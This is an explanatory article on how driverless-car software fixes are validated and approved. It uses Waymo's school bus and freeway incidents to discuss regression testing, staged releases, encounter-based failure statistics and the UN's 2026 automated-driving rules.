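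Engineers run the old and new versions on the same scenes and compare the results scene by scene. Suppose they use 20,000 recorded scenes, and the share handled correctly rises from 98.0 to 98.4 per cent. That is a net gain of 80 scenes, but the new version may have fixed 120 and broken 40. If 25 of the broken ones involve ambulances, the team should not release it, even if the average has improved. Engineers should keep a separate count for scenes they used to develop the fix.

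Waymo said only that it released its school bus correction after "successful validation". It didn't state in the filing how many tests it ran or what counted as a pass, so outsiders can't judge whether the validation was too narrow or the later failures had causes that no reasonable test would have covered.

#### Releasing in stages

Installing the new software on a few cars first limits the damage if it has a serious new fault. It also lets engineers directly compare cars running the new and old software in the same city and week. If the failure being fixed is rare, though, its absence during this first stage is little evidence that the fix works.

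*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying its cars have "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000 a week, the 12 citations over about seven weeks come to roughly one per 1,800 encounters. The table shows what each stage of a release could reveal if the fix had no effect.

| Stage | Encounters | Failures expected | Chance of seeing none |
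|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fleet for one week | 300 | 0.17 | 85% |
| Half the fleet for one week | 1,500 | 0.83 | 43% |
| Whole fleet for two weeks | 6,000 | 3.3 | 4% |

A fix that does nothing would therefore probably pass the first stage. Developers should move to the next stage after a set number of relevant encounters rather than a set number of days. They also need a rollback plan. Reinstalling the previous version is a poor option if it has the original defect, so developers may have to restrict where the cars drive instead.

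Evaluators also have to match each failure to the software version the car was running. Austin's lawyers complained of five violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Checking the software version in each car's log would show whether they did.

#### Monitoring by encounter

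After the release, the team needs to count encounters as well as failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters with no failures (by the rule of three), or about 47,400 with one failure.

At 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would need ten weeks to reach 30,000. But an encounter counts only if the bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. If only one in five buses in Waymo's count meets that description, the fleet would need 50 school weeks, longer than a US school year. Freeway closures may be rarer still. At 500 a week, the fleet would need more than a year. It returned to freeways nine days after the first installation, so most of the evidence for that decision had to come from elsewhere, such as simulation, track tests and drives with a specialist behind the wheel.

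Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on what share of violations lead to citations. From April to early November there were about 20 school weeks, or 60,000 encounters on the assumption above. The failure rate would be below 1 in 20,000 if every violation produced a citation, but the upper limit would rise to 1 in 4,000 if only one in five did.

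Austin could provide a better check. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and these record violations whether or not the car's software detected the bus. If Waymo compared when and where each bus stopped with its cars' positions, it could count every encounter, including those missing from its own object lists.

The team should also decide in advance how many failures would lead it to suspend operation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. Suppose the claimed failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the fleet has 12,000 encounters in four school weeks. It should average 1.2 failures over that period, and the chance of four or more is about 3 per cent, so four would be a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. The four violations in Austin between 11 December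 and 12 January would have reached that threshold if Waymo's fleet had about 3,000 relevant encounters a week. If it had 10,000 a week, the threshold would have been higher, because the claimed rate would predict about four failures in four weeks.

### Changing the software or restricting the ODD

Retraining a network can correct a fault wherever it occurs, without reducing the service. But it takes time, partly because the new version needs the full set of regression tests. Waymo's school bus correction reached the last car 56 days after the first known event, while the flood restriction took effect the same day. (Waymo doesn't say whether it retrained a network for the school bus correction or changed a hand-written priority.)

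A restriction is also easier to check, because the team can look for trips in the excluded area and should find none. But a restriction works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. School hours are known in advance and heavy rain is often forecast, but the company can't predict where police will slow traffic in the next ten minutes. A planned freeway closure is only partly predictable, because a crew may start early or move its cones. Keeping cars off all freeways avoids the need to predict closures, but it also rules out every freeway trip.

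In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until further software updates could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The requested restriction covered more than eight hours of each school day across the city. If human drivers have more injury crashes over the same distance, moving those trips to ordinary cars could cause injuries as well as prevent them. A narrower measure, such as routing cars away from scheduled bus stops when buses use them, would have been easier to defend. Koopman mentions using safety drivers as another option. The case for some temporary restriction was strong after violations continued despite the update, because the company could no longer assume that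 it understood all the causes.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo's main defence is that its cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. The comparison holds up fairly well and is a good reason not to shut down the whole service over one fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. A fault left in the software can affect more people as the fleet grows, even while the crash rate per mile falls.

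Waymo also says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since the Austin district issues more than 7,000 citations a year for passing its buses, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January case. Checking the claim requires the rate of illegal passes per encounter for both groups. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those rates or Waymo's own.

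An Austin police official said that about 98 per cent of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received 24. The comparison is partly unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does, but he has a point about learning from mistakes. All the cars run closely related software, so a violation by one suggests that the others could do the same.

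In another case, the benchmark was a model of a human driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison supports the claim that the car reacted quickly, but doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

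Waymo's injury record is weakest as evidence against the freeway ban. The closed-lane incidents caused no injuries, so they would not have raised the average injury rate, and Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. The DMV was concerned about people working in closed lanes. To address that concern, Waymo would have to report how many lane closures its cars encountered and how many they entered.

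## Using trial evidence for approval

Waymo has to convince the California DMV that its corrections work before its cars can return to the state's freeways, and much of the evidence will have to come from Waymo's own vehicles. In Europe and much of Asia, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator can investigate afterwards. Under both systems, the case for an automated vehicle relies heavily on the developer's own trials, which were often run for other reasons.

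### How trial data and certification data differ

| | Development trial | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and measure performance | Show that a named product meets a rule |
| Software | Often several versions | The version the manufacturer will sell |
| Choice of tests | The developer's | Set partly by the rule or the authority |
| Safety driver | Usually on board, and may prevent failures | The result must hold without a trained supervisor |
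| Independence | The developer's staff collect and label the data | Under type approval, an authority or a technical service it appoints checks the file |
| Disclosure | The company decides what to publish | The authority sees the file, but the public may see little of it |

Raw failure counts can make a careful developer look bad, because a team that seeks out roadworks, low sun and spray will record more failures than one that drives its usual routes on dry days. Developers should therefore keep the drives in which they looked for faults separate from a final run with frozen software and routes chosen in advance. The approval authority needs to see both to know what the team found and how well the finished product performs.

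### Carrying one claim into an approval file

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its motorway system detects a stationary vehicle in its lane at 130 metres or more on dry roads, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. The manufacturer wants approval for version 5 of the software, but much of the trial used version 4.

| Trial result | Use in the approval file | What the manufacturer must show first |
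|---|---|---|
| 1,800 dry encounters with version 5, no misses | Direct evidence | The ground truth would have revealed a miss, and the encounters come from many different places |
| 3,200 dry encounters with version 4 | Evidence about detection, after engineers rerun them with version 5 | The sensors are the same, and version 5 did not learn from these recordings |
| 200 wet encounters with version 5, no misses | Too few for a wet-road claim | About 2,800 more without a miss, or an ODD that excludes wet roads |
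| 200,000 km with safety drivers and no crash | Weak evidence about the car without them | How many dangerous errors the drivers caught |
| Takeover times from staged automation | Evidence about the driver's response | The production car has the same warning and controls |

The 1,800 encounters with the final version aren't enough on their own. By the rule of three, they show only that the miss rate is below 1 in 600. The manufacturer can add encounters recorded with earlier versions, because the stationary vehicles were there whichever version was driving. Engineers run the new detector on the raw data from those encounters, after checking that the replay reproduces the delays of the computer in the car.

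Suppose 200 of the old recordings went into training version 5. That leaves 3,000 old recordings for testing, or 4,800 with the newer ones. If version 5 misses none of them, the limit is 1 in 1,600, which supports the claim. With one miss, the limit would be about 1 in 1,010, which would only just support the claim.

In some of the old encounters, version 4 will have started braking before version 5 detects the vehicle, which gives the new detector extra time. Dropping these encounters would make version 5 look better than it is, because it was slow in all of them. The manufacturer should repeat them on a test track or count them as misses.

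Even then, the authority has evidence only about the detector, while the legal test is whether the whole vehicle is safe. The approval file must also show that the car brakes once it has detected another vehicle, and that the detector's remaining misses cause acceptably few crashes.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. WP.29 adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members generally recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

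Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as legally adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. The GTR has less direct force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

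Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both texts apply from Level 3 upwards. A guidance document presents the regulatory text in a table alongside explanations and examples. It adds no requirements, and GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, submitted it for WP.29's session of 16–20 November (GlobalAutoRegs).

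#### The safety management system and the safety case

A safety management system is the processes a company uses to find, assess and control risks, from design until the last vehicle leaves service. Auditors check the organisation as well as the car. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority verifies that the company's safety policy covers matters such as governance, the risks of automated driving and evidence of management's commitment. In a road trial, an auditor could ask who has the power to stop testing, and look for an occasion when that person used it. Such an audit might have exposed Uber's poor oversight of its operators before the Tempe crash.

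The safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Under the draft guidance, manufacturers may decide how to apply this standard, provided they explain their decision. They may compare the system with a model of a driver, data on real drivers or a description of good behaviour, and none of these is presumed to be better than the others.

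The choice of model driver can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car hits her at about 22 km/h. A model driver who starts at the same speed and takes one second to react would hit her at 39 km/h, so the automated car looks much safer. But a careful driver who had slowed to 30 km/h because of parked cars would have stopped after 14 metres. An authority should therefore ask whether the model driver anticipates hazards or only reacts to them.

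#### Simulation, track and road tests

Manufacturers have to show that each of their test environments, whether virtual, track or road, is credible for its purpose. For simulation, the early-2026 draft of the GTR even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulation tools, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States. The Alliance considers this too prescriptive and also objects that the draft sets no threshold for sufficient validation. The second objection is more serious because a well-qualified team can still stop testing too early. Trial recordings help because an assessor can use them to check simulated detections against real ones, case by case.

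The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, which reveal large discrepancies better than small ones. If a manufacturer claims one failure in 10,000 encounters but the true rate is one in 100, an authority that stages 50 encounters has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing any failure.

The authority can learn more from the same 50 encounters by checking a measurement that the manufacturer has predicted. If the manufacturer's file gives a predicted first detection distance of about 210 metres and the authority measures 150 to 170 metres in ten runs, the prediction is wrong even if the car stops every time. The authority should itself choose the details of the scene and not announce them beforehand.

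Assessors will also have to deal with gaps in Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom told the drafting group in September that some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. A manufacturer and an authority could then disagree about what evidence a requirement needs, or two authorities could reach different answers.

#### Handing control to a person

The rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", who must be ready to take over, from those that don't. The engineering society SAE proposed clarifying in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic rules, after leaving the ODD.

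In September and October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for the handover. GlobalAutoRegs lists several changes:

- The car would suspend any video or game it provides when the handover starts.
- The system would give up control gradually, and could take it back if the person was not driving safely.
- If the person was still not "suitably engaged" when the available time ran out, the car would carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.
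- To count as engaged, the person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately. Looking at mirrors would count as well as looking ahead.

The Gothenburg results support these proposals, since some drivers there deactivated the automation without first looking at the road. The proposals would still need testing with ordinary drivers, because a system that wrongly judges a driver inattentive might refuse to hand over control.

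#### Reporting in service

Manufacturers must store safety-relevant data and keep monitoring the vehicles after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, says the draft GTR requires prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on broader trends. The draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance objects that the injury threshold could cover someone who buys a bandage, and that the tow threshold could cover minor sensor damage that makes a car undrivable. These are fair points about the number of reports, but the two thresholds alone would miss a car that illegally passes a school bus without causing injury or damage.

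Near misses could provide earlier warnings. The European Commission presented a study of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But an automated car would calculate that distance from its own list of detected objects, so if it missed the vehicle ahead, the measure would wrongly indicate a clear road.

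### Approval in California, the EU, the UK and the US

| Place | Decision before public use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | State permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment | New rules adopted in April 2026 |
| European Union | Type approval by a national authority | Regulation of 2022, amended since |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation by the government | Act passed in 2024, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
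| United States (federal) | None for a vehicle that meets existing standards | Voluntary guidance under revision |

California's staged permits require a company to gather evidence before it reduces supervision. The 2026 rules also call for a description of the company's safety case, which can explain why results with a safety driver should hold without one. Mileage from an earlier stage can rule out only a very poor system. If a company drives 50,000 miles at one stage without an injury crash, its true rate could still be one per 16,700 miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one per 265,000.

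The EU's rules are closer to Regulation 185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The 2022 text combines an audit of the safety management system with tests by the authority, a credibility assessment for simulation and reports from vehicles in service. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show from driving data alone that a system meets this limit, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion km at an average of 40 km/h. Trial data can therefore support only part of the case for approval.

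According to EUR-Lex, EU law can adopt UN regulations as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to its own rules. The EU could adopt Regulation 185 in either way.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a standard similar to the UN's. The government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle needs a named organisation responsible for how it drives. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026, before the full system takes effect.

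US federal law has no comparable approval stage. Manufacturers certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly concern the vehicle rather than the quality of its automated driving. They need an exemption if, for example, the vehicle lacks controls that a standard requires, but the exemption does not certify that the vehicle detects pedestrians reliably. NHTSA opened its exemption programme to domestic manufacturers in August 2025 and gave the first such exemption to Zoox, according to its report to Congress.

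NHTSA (2024) also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme with an independent assessment of each applicant. The agency is now revising its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases, validation and driverless deployment. Comments are open until July 2027. Until the United States adopts binding rules of this kind, a company can follow the GTR's methods, but NHTSA can't refuse permission to sell a car over a weak safety case.

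### Evidence for the learned component

The UN rules cover assessment of the vehicle and the company. ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification published in 2024, covers the learned component more closely. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to errors that arise from data and training. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

The developer starts from a hazard to the vehicle and derives requirements for the component, such as the pedestrian detector's target of one failure in 200,000 encounters. It then specifies what the training and test data must contain, checks the labels, tests the trained network and analyses the causes of its errors. An assurance argument connects this evidence to the requirement. The developer must also plan how to monitor the component in use.

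A reviewer of the detector might ask how many wheelchair users appear in the night-time test data, who labelled them, and whether the same streets appear in the training data. The reviewer can't learn any of this from a mean score over the whole dataset. The specification sets no universal pass mark, so a developer can follow it carefully and still conclude that the detector isn't good enough.

UN drafters are taking a similar approach. In one working document, they treat data as a safety-relevant engineering product and call for confidence based on several kinds of evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. Two rounds of amendments to the UN rules are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029.

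#### When the manufacturer retrains the network

An approval applies to a defined product, and retraining changes that product even if the hardware stays the same. Another UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to control software updates and determine whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, they have to go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. The effect of retraining is hard to determine because the detector may behave differently on any road in the ODD.

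In October 2026, the Netherlands presented the idea of an "AI management system", in which authorities would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. One stated aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. This is attractive because a full assessment could take longer than the interval between releases, and delaying a fix might keep a dangerous fault on the road. But Waymo's school bus defect arose from an update that had gone through the company's own release process.

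As a compromise, the manufacturer and the authority could agree in advance which changes need no new approval. They might allow retraining with the same sensors, network design and ODD, provided the new version passes a locked set of regression tests and does not fail any emergency-vehicle scene that the previous version passed. A new camera or an extension to snowy roads would require a fresh assessment. The authority should withhold some of the test scenes from the manufacturer, since a company that reruns the same scenes before each release will gradually fit its software to them.

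### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This choice remains controversial.

The best argument for fixed tests is that everyone knows what counts as a failure. A regulator can buy a car, repeat the test and order a recall if the car fails. Companies face the same requirement, and none can choose a benchmark driver that suits it. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. The Alliance argues that the "competent and careful" standard isn't, because the GTR gives neither a baseline nor a method of showing equivalence. It makes a similar complaint about the draft's statement that the system's driving "shall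 not cause collisions", which no car could guarantee in every circumstance.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that no fixed list covers all the conditions in which a learned component might fail. If a rule specifies a pedestrian dummy at 40 km/h, developers can train the network on thousands of recordings of that dummy. The car will pass, but it may be no better at detecting a person in a carnival costume. A parking system and a motorway lorry also have different hazards, so a common test must omit some of them or include many that don't apply. A safety case requires the manufacturer to identify the hazards of its own design and explain how it controlled them.

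The Alliance wants measurable criteria in place of a general comparison with human drivers, but it also says that a measurable human benchmark is still being researched. Removing the safety case now would leave regulators with neither the general comparison nor measurable criteria.

Fixed tests and safety cases work better together than alone. Fixed tests can set a minimum for common tasks, such as stopping for a pedestrian or a red light, with speeds and positions that the authority varies without notice. The safety case has to cover everything else, including rare conditions. Consumer Reports wants a similar combination of enforceable standards and independently checked safety cases. In its 2024 survey of US adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. China has set more detailed requirements than the GTR. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4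 systems, published in July 2026, applies to new types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Assessors who depend on the manufacturer's data

Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Even a diligent reviewer may know only what the manufacturer has recorded, labelled and chosen to submit. The manufacturer also employs most of the people who understand the system. Under type approval, the manufacturer commonly pays the technical service that tests the vehicle, which gives that service a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

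An outside reviewer who receives only summaries still depends on the manufacturer's account of the trial. Suppose a manufacturer submits 3,000 encounters with stationary vehicles, all labelled as successful detections, and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. A reviewer who checks the raw recordings of 300 encounters picked at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that is mislabelled. But if the manufacturer's software found the encounters by searching its own object lists, the 3,000 won't include any vehicles it never detected. To find those, the reviewer has to sample from the hours of driving instead and use a separate reference to identify stationary vehicles.

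Supplier secrecy can make such checks harder. The UK and its approval agency have considered letting suppliers get an automated driving system approved separately from the vehicle. One audit could then serve several carmakers, but the supplier and a carmaker might withhold information from each other and dispute who was responsible for a failure. The Alliance worries that disclosure could expose trade secrets and personal data. Reviewers can reduce this risk by examining recordings at the manufacturer's premises, as long as they choose the recordings and can rerun the exact software.

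Evidence from outside the manufacturer, such as school bus camera footage, police reports and road authorities' records of lane closures, can reveal events missing from a company's logs. To calculate how often these events occur, the authority also needs to know how far the cars drove and where. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA to require companies to report mileage with the automation engaged, whether the car had left its ODD and whether remote staff were involved. NHTSA, however, seems to be moving towards shorter incident reports, as its notice of proposed renewal describes changes to reduce the burden on companies (NHTSA).
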